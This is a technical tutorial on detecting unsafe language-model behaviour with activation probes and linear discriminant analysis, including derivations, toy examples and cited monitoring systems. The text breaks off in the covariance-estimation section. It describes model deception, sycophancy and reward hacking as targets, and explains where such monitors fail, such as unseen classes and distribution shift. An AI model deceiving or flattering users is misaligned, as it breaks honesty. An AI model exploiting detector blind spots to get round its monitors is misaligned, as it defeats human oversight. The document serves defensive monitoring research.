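# Dimensionality reduction of model internals for detecting classes of unsafe behaviour

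## Why compress a model's internal activity to detect unsafe behaviour?

Dimensionality reduction replaces a long list of numbers with a short one that keeps the information needed for a particular task. Safety researchers apply it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM computes thousands of numbers at every step as it processes text, and some combinations of them differ measurably between harmless and harmful requests, or between honest and deceptive answers. A projection reduces these numbers to a few, and a small classifier raises an alarm if those few indicate unsafe behaviour. A standard projection is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses labelled examples to find the combinations that best separate the classes.

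Detectors that use a model's internal activity are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the detectors now used in public versions of Gemini to identify requests for help with cyberattacks.

### From a text to a single vector

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use), and each layer adds its output to every token's vector. An activation is a token's vector after a given layer, which equals its initial vector plus the outputs of all layers up to that point (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Each activation contains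 d numbers, where d depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which looks for unsupported statements in model answers, used a model of 3 billion parameters with a d of 2,048 and one of 14 billion with a d of 5,120.

A prompt of 200 tokens therefore produces 200 × 32 = 6,400 activations in that model, or about 26 million numbers. Most detectors keep one vector per prompt or response, so their designers have to pick a layer and a way of combining activations across tokens.

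The choice of layer matters less. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer 44% of the way through the model in advance, then tested ten depths in three models. On average, their layer scored within 0.004 of the best one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), accuracy over 14 categories of harm varied by about 3 percentage points between layers and about 8 between models. But the best layer depends on the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found it at layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief at the expense of accuracy) and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. They suspect that more complicated judgements form in later layers.

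Combining tokens, or pooling, needs more care. A detector can use only the last token's activation, which can carry information from everything before it, or the average over all tokens. The better choice depends on where the evidence is. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the model either agrees with a professor that Bishkek is in Germany or corrects him, and the two replies differ only in the final word. The last token worked better there because averaging diluted that word with the words the replies shared. Averaging worked better for high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread through the text.

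Averaging can fail almost completely on very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of program code, and a linear detector using the average missed 99% of them. The miss rate was 3% for a design that took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest.

### What a probe does with the vector

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on activations while leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of the d numbers by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

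Suppose a toy model's activations have just two numbers. Four ordinary requests give (0, 0), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (6, 6), and four requests for help breaking into someone's computer give (3, 0), (5, 4), (7, 2) and (9, 6). The ordinary requests average (3, 3) and the break-in requests (6, 3), so the averages differ only in the first number. A simple first attempt at a detector uses only that number as the score and flags everything above 4.5, halfway between the two averages. It catches the break-in requests that score 5, 7 and 9, misses the one that scores 3, and wrongly flags the ordinary request that scores 6. Using one number instead of two is already a dimensionality reduction. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) addresses whether the second number should have been discarded.

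### Harmful requests and model misconduct

People use "unsafe" to describe both harmful content in a user's request, such as asking for instructions for a weapon or an intrusion, and misconduct by the model itself, such as deception, sycophancy, or reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what was intended). Either can occur without the other. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses, the request is harmful but the model has behaved well. A model that lies about whether its code passed the tests may have been given an innocent request.

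The difference affects which tokens the probe gets. Kramár and colleagues give theirs only the user's input. Bajwa and Poesio want to detect conduct, so for deception and sycophancy they give theirs only the reply. For deception, they place a truncated statement of fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", after a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The reply is identical in both versions. They exclude the system prompt from the probe's input because it contains the label, and a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting the word "deceptive".

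Scoring the model's reply as well as the user's request does not by itself make a classifier a misconduct detector, however. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that scores both together, but its purpose is still to stop users from extracting dangerous information. High accuracy on that task is not evidence that the system can detect a model that deceives its user without being asked to.

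### Three reasons to compress, of unequal strength

The first reason is that training data is scarce. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception training set from 306 facts, each in an honest and a deceptive version, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. When dimensions outnumber examples like this, some linear probe will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the probe detects deception. A classifier that works on three or seven numbers is far less able to fit chance patterns.

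Researchers must still find the right three or seven dimensions. LDA needs an estimate of how activations vary within each class, and for d = 4,096 that estimate is a matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this matrix has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and the standard LDA formula requires one. Supervised compression therefore moves the problem of scarce data to fitting the projection, where statisticians have tools for it. How scarce the data is also depends on the class. Anthropic's researchers could generate about 70,000 synthetic training prompts for a detector of biological-weapons requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, while a newly discovered kind of misconduct may have only a few dozen examples.

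The second reason is cost. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's comparison of probes with the established approach, which was to run a second language model as a filter. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running the model. A probe saves money by reusing activations that the guarded model has already computed. The team trained both kinds of detector to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons.

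| Detector | Added computation, as % of the guarded model's own | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, four sizes | 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 | the yardstick |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.1 (illustrative) | below the smallest classifier |
| Probe, highest moving average of token scores | 0.1 (illustrative) | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe on a question appended to the prompt | 3 | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
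| Copy of the model's final layer, retrained | 4.25 (illustrative) | close to the 25% classifier |

The figures are illustrative substitutes for confidential ones, so the 0.1% is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The team also had only attacks that testers had written against other systems, and none aimed at the probes. Still, later work supports the general finding. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. The probes used about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

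That saving comes entirely from reusing activations, not from reducing dimensions. The detector in *Grounding Probes* standardises the activation, projects it and applies a linear classifier. These three steps combine into a single weighted sum over the original d numbers, which takes under half a millisecond. A linear probe without any projection would need the same computation. Compression does save computation when the classifier is more elaborate. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) feeds all 4,096 numbers into a neural network with more than 12 million parameters. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts that first compresses with LDA and needs only 288.

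HERALD also illustrates the third reason, that a person can inspect a few features. It finds one LDA direction per layer, measures how strongly the prompt's last token points along each, and summarises the resulting curve in seven numbers, including its final height, how steadily it rises and the layer where it starts to rise sharply. That layer is around 7 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and around 19 for social stereotypes. An auditor can plot this curve, but can't usefully plot 4,096 raw numbers. However, a direction called "harm" is named after its training labels, and it may track something cruder. In a 2025 LASR Labs project, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, and one probe flagged a message about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit.

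Supervised reduction methods, such as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), use labelled examples to keep the directions that separate the classes. Unsupervised methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), work without labels and keep the directions along which activations vary most, whatever the cause. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 70 works, lists both probes trained on labels and PCA among the ways researchers look for unsafe behaviour inside models.

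### Known, unseen and changing classes

How much to trust a detector depends heavily on the inputs it receives in use. The easier case is a known class, a kind of unsafe behaviour with labelled training examples, like the break-in requests in the toy model. Even then, distribution shift (any difference between the training data and the data in use) can make a detector less accurate. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes were nearly perfect on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but the best of them scored only 0.706, where 0.5 is chance, on role-play scenarios with a different format.

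An unseen class has no labelled examples. If someone asked the toy model about poisons, its eight training examples would not determine whether the first number landed above or below 4.5. The designer can hope that the direction for break-ins also responds to poisons, or can model normal activity and flag whatever departs from it.

Some classes of unsafe behaviour also change over time. Attackers rephrase their requests, developers change what is allowed, and companies replace the model, which changes the activations. A projection may therefore become unsuitable within months of being fitted.

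### Measuring a detector, and the trouble with rare events

The toy probe's results fit in a small table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in requests | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary requests | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Recall is the share of unsafe examples the probe flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe examples it flags, 1 of 4, or 25%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, again 3 of 4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.75 here. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports precision of 0.841, recall of 0.814 and F1 of 0.827 on BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful and harmless exchanges.

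All of these depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a random unsafe example scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toy data contain four break-in requests and four ordinary ones, which make 16 pairs. The break-in requests with scores of 7 and 9 rank above all four ordinary requests, the one with a score of 5 ranks above three, and the one with a score of 3 ranks above two. The break-in request therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

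Half of the toy requests are unsafe, but in real traffic the share is tiny. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, and that a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 requests, 100 are unsafe, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe requests. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. Precision and F1 from a benchmark with many unsafe examples are therefore poor estimates of precision on real traffic.

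AUROC can hide the same problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator could use in practice. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. A prompted 70-billion-parameter model caught about 55%. False-positive rates also vary with the kind of safe request. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

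One way developers limit false alarms is to weight them heavily when choosing a probe's threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. Another way is to have the probe pass traffic to a larger classifier instead of refusing it on its own. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

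## How does linear discriminant analysis choose its directions?

Linear discriminant analysis chooses directions along which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread of examples within each class. Ronald Fisher proposed this criterion in 1936. The method needs only the class averages and two matrices, all of which can be computed by hand for the toy model from the previous section.

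The toy probe should have used both of the model's numbers. It used only the first because ordinary requests and break-in requests have the same average on the second.

### Scatter within and between classes

The break-in requests have mean m₁ = (6, 3) and the ordinary requests have mean m₂ = (3, 3). Subtracting each request's class mean leaves the same four deviations in both classes: (−3, −3), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 3).

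The within-class scatter matrix, S_W, adds up the squares and products of these deviations. Over all eight requests the squares of the first number sum to 40, the squares of the second also sum to 40, and the products of the two sum to 32. S_W therefore has the rows (40, 32) and (32, 40). The 32 reflects a correlation: within either class, requests with a high first number tend to have a high second number too. The general formula is

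S_W = sum over all classes k, and all examples x in class k, of (x − mₖ)(x − mₖ)ᵀ

The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a d × d table of products. Dividing S_W by the number of examples gives the within-class covariance, Σ. S_W and Σ differ only in scale, so using either gives the same directions.

The between-class scatter matrix, S_B, does the same for the class means. With nₖ examples in class k and an overall mean m,

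S_B = sum over all classes k of nₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ

In the toy data m = (4.5, 3), and each class mean differs from it by 1.5 in the first number only. S_B therefore has 8 × 1.5² = 18 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley, 2019) explains that S_W and S_B add up to the total scatter around the overall mean, so the labels split the data's variation into a part within classes and a part between them. The paper first defines S_B for several classes without the factor nₖ, but mentions that some researchers include it. With two classes the choice changes only the scale of S_B. With more than two, including nₖ favours directions that separate the largest classes, which matters if a dataset has 10,000 examples of one harm and 50 of another.

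### The ratio and its eigenvalue problem

A direction w is a list of d weights, and the score of an activation x along it is wᵀx, the weighted sum of its numbers. The scores have a within-class scatter of wᵀS_W w and a between-class scatter of wᵀS_B w. LDA maximises the ratio of the two:

J(w) = wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

Using only the first number, w = (1, 0), gives a ratio of 18/40 = 0.45. Using only the second, w = (0, 1), gives a ratio of 0. Subtracting the second from the first, w = (1, −1), gives a ratio of 18/16 = 1.125. The second number doesn't separate the classes by itself, but it rises and falls with the first within each class, so subtracting it cancels much of the variation unrelated to break-ins.

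To find the best w, notice that doubling w multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by four and leaves J unchanged. It is therefore enough to fix wᵀS_W w = 1 and maximise wᵀS_B w. A constrained problem of this kind calls for a Lagrange multiplier λ and the function

wᵀS_B w − λ(wᵀS_W w − 1)

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives 2S_B w − 2λS_W w = 0, or

S_B w = λS_W w

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem; an ordinary one has the identity matrix in place of S_W. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that λ = J(w), so each solution's eigenvalue is also its ratio. The rule is therefore to take the solution with the largest λ, which *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (2019) derives in the same way.

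For the toy data, that solution is w = (5, −4). As a check, S_B w = (90, 0) and S_W w = (72, 0), so λ = 90/72 = 1.25. The ordinary requests score 0, −6, 12 and 6, and the break-in requests score 15, 9, 27 and 21. The break-in request scores higher than the ordinary one in 15 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.94. A threshold of 8 catches all four break-in requests with one false alarm, whereas a probe on the first number alone gives at least two false alarms when it catches all four. No linear probe can separate these eight requests perfectly, because the ordinary request (4, 2) lies halfway between two break-in requests, (3, 0) and (5, 4).

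### Why K classes give at most K − 1 directions

S_B is built only from the K vectors from the overall mean to each class mean. Weighted by class size, these vectors sum to zero, so any K − 1 of them determine the last one, and together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. For example, two class means lie on a line, and three lie in a plane. S_B w is always a combination of the K vectors, so the eigenvalue problem has at most K − 1 independent solutions with λ above zero. Along any further solution, all class means get the same score and the ratio is zero.

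*Riemannian optimization with a preconditioning scheme on the generalized Stiefel manifold* (2019) describes LDA as reducing d dimensions to one fewer than the number of classes, though a designer may keep only the leading few. Each new direction has the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance among directions whose scores are uncorrelated, within classes, with those of the directions already chosen.

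A detector with 14 kinds of harm and one safe class can thus compress 4,096 numbers to at most 14. HERALD, the detector of harmful prompts from the previous section, has one LDA direction per layer because it separates two classes, harmful and harmless. The limit depends on the labels and has nothing to do with how many kinds of unsafe behaviour the model represents internally. If a dataset labels ten different kinds simply "unsafe", LDA has one direction for all ten. (A later section works through an example with three classes.)

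### Two classes: the mean difference, corrected for spread

With two classes the eigenvalue problem has a direct solution. Write δ = m₁ − m₂ for the mean difference. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) gives the two-class S_B as (n₁n₂/n) δδᵀ, where n is the total number of examples. So S_B w = (n₁n₂/n) δ(δᵀw), and since δᵀw is a single number, S_B w points along δ whatever w is. The equation S_B w = λS_W w then requires S_W w to point along δ too, which gives

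w ∝ S_W⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

where ∝ means "equal up to scale". In the toy data S_W⁻¹ has the rows (40, −32) and (−32, 40), both divided by 576. Multiplying it by δ = (3, 0) gives a multiple of (5, −4), as before. The next section deals with the case where S_W has no inverse.

The formula is easier to picture if the data is whitened first. Whitening rescales the data and recombines correlated variables so that the spread within classes is 1 in every direction. This turns an elongated, tilted cloud of points into a round one. No direction is then noisier than another, so the best direction is the one that joins the two class means.

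*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) turns this picture into a short proof. Suppose q = Σ^(−1/2)δ is the mean difference after whitening and u = Σ^(1/2)w is the direction corresponding to w. The quantity to maximise, (wᵀδ)²/(wᵀΣw), then becomes (uᵀq)²/(uᵀu). This is the squared length of q times the squared cosine of the angle between u and q, so it is largest when u and q are parallel. Converting back to the original coordinates gives w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)q = Σ⁻¹δ. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studies how language models represent true and false statements, also describes one of its probes as a projection onto the mean difference after whitening.

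### A worked example with two populations

Eight requests are too few to measure accuracy precisely, so from here on the toy model uses two whole populations with new numbers. Safe requests average (0, 0), and requests of unsafe class A average (3, 2). In both classes, the first number has a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3) and the second has a variance of 1. The two numbers are uncorrelated, and each follows a bell-shaped normal (Gaussian) distribution.

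Along the mean-difference direction, w = (3, 2), the average safe score is 0 and the average class A score is 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. The scores within each class have a variance of 3² × 9 + 2² × 1 = 85, and so a standard deviation of √85 ≈ 9.22. A threshold midway between the averages, at 6.5, is 6.5/9.22 ≈ 0.705 standard deviations from each. In a normal distribution, 76% of values fall on the same side of such a threshold as the mean, so the probe classifies 76% of each class correctly.

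In this example, LDA divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance of the corresponding number, which gives (3/9, 2/1) = (1/3, 2). Multiplying by 3 gives whole numbers, w = (1, 6). The averages along w are 0 and 1 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 15. The variance is 1² × 9 + 6² × 1 = 45, and the standard deviation is about 6.71. The midpoint, 7.5, lies 7.5/6.71 ≈ 1.118 standard deviations from each average, so the accuracy is 87%.

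Here are both directions next to each of the two numbers used alone. Separation is the distance between the average scores divided by the standard deviation. AUROC comes from dividing the separation by √2 and looking up the result in the cumulative normal distribution, a standard formula that Ying and colleagues restate.

| Direction w | Distance between average scores | Standard deviation | Separation | Accuracy | AUROC |
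|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), first number only | 3 | 3 | 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| (0, 1), second number only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| (3, 2), mean difference | 13 | 9.22 | 1.41 | 76% | 0.84 |
| (1, 6), LDA | 15 | 6.71 | 2.24 | 87% | 0.94 |

The mean-difference probe does worse than the second number by itself. It puts more weight on the first number because the averages differ by 3 there and by only 2 on the second, but the first number is also three times as noisy. LDA still uses the first number to improve the separation slightly. When numbers are uncorrelated, their squared separations add up, so the best possible separation is √(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24, compared with 2 for the second number alone.

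Whitening gives the same direction. Dividing the first number by 3 makes both spreads equal to 1 and moves the class A average to (1, 2). The mean difference is also (1, 2), so the score is x₁/3 + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the original numbers. This is one third of the LDA score x₁ + 6x₂.

The spread of real activations is far more uneven than 9 to 1. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), activations with 8,192 numbers had an effective dimensionality below 100, so a small number of directions held most of the variance. Correlations, which the second toy example leaves out, also matter. Ying and colleagues used the similarity between two datasets' probe directions, weighted by the covariance of the data, to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on the other. On eight general language benchmarks, the similarity weighted by the full covariance accounted for 94%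 of the differences in AUROC. When they dropped the correlations and kept only each number's variance, it accounted for 0.2%.

### When LDA is the best possible classifier

Nothing in the derivation from the ratio assumes any particular distribution. A second derivation does, and it gives a stronger result. Suppose that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and that all classes share one covariance, Σ. The logarithm of a class's density at x is then −½(x − mₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − mₖ) plus a constant. Subtracting one class's expression from the other's cancels the quadratic term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, since both classes have it. As *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) sets out, the log-odds that x belongs to class 1 are linear in x:

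log-odds = (m₁ − m₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½(m₁ + m₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m₁ − m₂) + log(π₁/π₂)

where π₁ and π₂ are the shares of the two classes in the traffic. The weights on x are the LDA direction again. Under this model no classifier of any kind, linear or not, makes fewer errors on average, and Sadeghi and Becker add that no other score has a higher AUROC.

An operator may not want the classifier that makes the fewest errors. When safe and unsafe requests are equally common, the toy classifier flags a request if x₁ + 6x₂ exceeds 7.5. If only 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, the last term of the formula lowers the log-odds by 6.9, and the threshold rises to about 28, almost two standard deviations above the class A average. With that threshold, the classifier makes the fewest errors but catches only about 2% of unsafe requests. The direction is still right, but the operator has to set the threshold by weighing missed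 attacks against false alarms.

The model behind linear discriminant analysis assumes that each class is normally distributed and that all classes share a covariance. Ying and colleagues measured the scores of single classes along many probe directions and found most of them close to normal. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases and excess kurtosis within ±1 in 79% (both are zero for a normal distribution). Most of the clear exceptions came from a dataset of sycophantic lies. These results give some support to the assumption of normality, but they don't test whether the covariance is shared.

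Classes often have unequal covariances, which violates an assumption of LDA. None of the real datasets in *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2017) had equal covariances, though none of them were language model activations. LDA matched methods designed for unequal covariances on three datasets, and the paper's own method beat LDA on all the others. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh and Crowley, 2019) shows that when covariances are unequal, the quadratic terms in the formula no longer cancel, so the best boundary is curved. Quadratic discriminant analysis fits that curve, but it needs a separate covariance matrix for each class.

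When the two class covariances differ, LDA's ranking suffers less than its accuracy. Ying and colleagues restate two results that together imply that the LDA direction still has the highest AUROC of any linear score, if scores in each class are normal and Σ is the unweighted average of the two covariances. The midpoint threshold is no longer justified, because the class with the wider spread crosses it more often.

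When the classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, the linear discriminant is useless but the quadratic one still works, according to *StatPatternRecognition*, which describes a software package for particle physics. Logistic regression would not help either. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that when class means are equal, the best linear predictor under the usual training losses gives the same output for every input.

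*GO-LDA* (2023) warns that LDA can also be unreliable when a class has several clusters, because it separates class means, and a mean may lie where the class has few examples. Suppose half of class A is centred at (3, 2) and the other half at (3, −2). The class mean is then (3, 0), and LDA chooses the direction (1, 0), which ignores the second number. Accuracy falls to 69%, while a crude rule that flags any request whose second number lies outside −1.2 to 1.2 gets 78%. Giving the two halves separate labels would let LDA use both numbers, because three classes allow two directions.

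Marks and Tegmark found a similar case in LLaMA-2-13B, where true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and statements with "smaller" separate along the opposite one. Pooling the two sets cancels most of the mean difference along that axis. This helped their probes, which did better on other kinds of statements when trained on both sets, probably because the axis tracked something other than truth. The same cancellation would hurt a safety detector if both clusters were real kinds of unsafe behaviour.

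### Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe

Most linear probes are trained with logistic regression. It uses the same linear formula for the log-odds as linear discriminant analysis, but fits the weights directly to the labels, without estimating means or a covariance. Marks and Tegmark prove that both methods find the same direction if the shared-covariance Gaussian model holds and data is unlimited. In the toy example, both would find (1, 6).

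LDA and logistic regression differ when data is limited or the Gaussian model is wrong. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) restates Bradley Efron's 1975 result that logistic regression uses large samples less efficiently than LDA if the Gaussian model holds, and that this disadvantage generally grows as the classes move further apart. If the model is wrong, logistic regression can be more flexible, as *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes.

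A third case, common with activations, is training data that a linear probe can separate perfectly. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) then converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. That boundary depends on only a few borderline examples, while LDA computes its means and covariance from every example. The difference between the two methods may be small in practice. When Ying and colleagues replaced logistic directions with LDA directions in their transfer predictions, the fit improved in nearly every condition, but by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

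Marks and Tegmark worried about a different weakness of logistic regression. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the unrelated feature. Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, starts from the difference between the class means. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, they multiply this difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which makes the probe identical to LDA. For other datasets, they omit this correction because the covariance may differ.

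In the larger models they tested, mass-mean probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression. The two methods differed more when the researchers added their directions to a model's activations to make it treat false statements as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones, the mean difference from statements about cities scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55 respectively. Sadeghi and Becker later compared a range of directions between LDA and the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that best changed the model's behaviour were closer to the mean difference than the directions that best detected the concept were.

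An auditor should therefore be careful about reading LDA weights as a description of unsafe activity. In the example with eight requests, the second number has a weight of −4 because it corrects the first number, not because break-in requests have lower second numbers than ordinary ones. Multiplying the weights by the within-class covariance undoes this correction and gives a multiple of the mean difference, which does describe how the classes differ. In the example, S_W times (5, −4) is (72, 0), a multiple of the mean difference (3, 0).

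### What the projection discards

After whitening, LDA keeps the directions that connect the class means and discards every direction at right angles to them. With two classes and d = 4,096, it discards 4,095 dimensions, regardless of how much the activations vary along them or what the model uses them for. LDA has to compare the class means after whitening because a number whose mean doesn't differ between classes, such as the second number in the eight requests, can still help separate them through its correlation with another number.

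If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, discarding these dimensions loses no information that separates the labelled classes, because the discarded part of an activation has the same distribution in all of them. This may not hold for a class without labels. In the two-population example, the whitened mean difference is (1, 2), so LDA discards the direction (2, −1), which corresponds to a shift of (6, −1) in the original numbers. If requests about poisons, absent from the training data, average (6, −1) with the same spread as the other classes, their whitened average is √5 away from the safe average, as far as class A's. But their average LDA score is 6 + 6 × (−1) = 0, the same as for safe requests, so at the threshold of 7.5 the probe flags 13% of them, the same share as for safe requests.

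## How is it fitted when there are more dimensions than examples?

The two-class LDA formula multiplies the mean difference δ by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so engineers use a modified estimate that can be inverted. In HERALD, the detector of harmful prompts from the first section, using the raw estimate lowers F1 by about 25 points (on a scale of 0 to 100), while choosing one sensible modification over another changes it by about one point.

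### Why the estimate cannot be inverted

Bajwa and Poesio's 306 pairs of honest and deceptive examples give 612 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Subtracting the class mean from each activation leaves 612 deviations. The deviations within each class sum to zero, so together they span at most 610 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,486, the estimated variance within each class is exactly zero.

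LDA divides by these variances. Let Σ̂ be the covariance estimated from the examples, u₁, u₂ and so on its eigenvectors (directions along which the examples are uncorrelated), and s₁, s₂ and so on the estimated variances along them. Then

w = sum over all i of (uᵢᵀδ / sᵢ) uᵢ

Each term divides the mean difference along one direction by the variance there. If sᵢ is zero, the term is undefined. If the class means also differ along that direction, it gives the meaningless perfect fit described in the first section.

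With somewhat more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists but isn't necessarily reliable. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the largest estimated variances are too large and the smallest too small. If every true variance is 1, the estimates from n examples in d dimensions range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For d = 4,096 and n = 6,800, that is from 0.05 to 3.2. Dividing by 0.05 instead of 1 multiplies any noise in the mean difference by 20. Ledoit and Wolf compare estimating the covariance matrix of 100 variables from 200 observations to estimating the variance of a single variable from two observations.

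Suppose we add a third number to the two-population example, with a variance of 1 and the same average in both classes, so it carries no information. In a small sample, its estimated variance might be 0.05 and its estimated class averages might differ by 0.5, while the estimates for the first two numbers are correct. LDA then gives the useless number a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, compared with 1/3 and 2 for the useful ones, and accuracy on new requests falls from 87% to 60%. A single number would rarely have estimates this far off, but among all combinations of thousands of numbers, the one that varies least in the sample usually does.

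### Modified estimates

The simplest modification, called ridge, adds a positive constant λ to every variance:

Σ_ridge = Σ̂ + λI

where I is the identity matrix. No variance can then be smaller than λ, so the inverse exists and no direction gets an enormous weight.

Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage blends the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_LW = (1 − α)Σ̂ + αvI

Here v is the average of the estimated variances and α is a number between 0 and 1. Ledoit and Wolf derive a formula for α from the data, α = b²/g². The denominator g² is the sum of the squared entries of Σ̂ − vI, which measures how far the estimate is from the simple matrix. The numerator b² estimates the error in Σ̂:

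b² = (1/n²) × sum over all examples of ‖xxᵀ − Σ̂‖²

where x is an example's deviation from its class mean, ‖·‖² again means the sum of squared entries, and b² is capped at g². If the examples disagree strongly about the covariance, b² is large and the blend relies more on the simple matrix.

Dividing Σ_LW by 1 − α gives Σ̂ + λI with λ = αv/(1 − α), so Ledoit-Wolf produces the same direction as ridge with that λ. It chooses λ automatically, but it does so by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance estimate, and the resulting λ may not be the best one for classification.

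With full shrinkage (α = 1), the estimated covariance has no effect and w is proportional to δ, so LDA gives the mean-difference direction. The table applies several estimates to the three-number example, with λ and α chosen by hand.

| Covariance used | Weights | Accuracy on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | (0.33, 2, 10) | 60% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.30, 1, 0.48) | 85% |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.2 | (0.38, 1.36, 0.70) | 84% |
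| Shrinkage, α = 1 (mean difference) | (3, 2, 0.5) | 76% |

Some published "LDA" directions are mean-difference directions, the method in the last row. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) calls a mean-difference direction "LDA" because the two coincide when the within-class covariance is spherical, meaning that variance is equal in every direction. Activations are far from spherical, so the label can mislead.

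A diagonal covariance keeps each number's variance and sets all correlations to zero, so the weights follow the same rule as in the two-population example. A few hundred examples are enough, since 612 examples estimate a single variance to within about 6%. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford call this approach "an extreme regularization", and statisticians also call it naive Bayes or the independence rule.

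The remaining option is to run PCA first and LDA second. If the columns of U are the k directions of greatest variance, with k well below the number of examples, then

w = U(UᵀΣ̂U)⁻¹Uᵀδ

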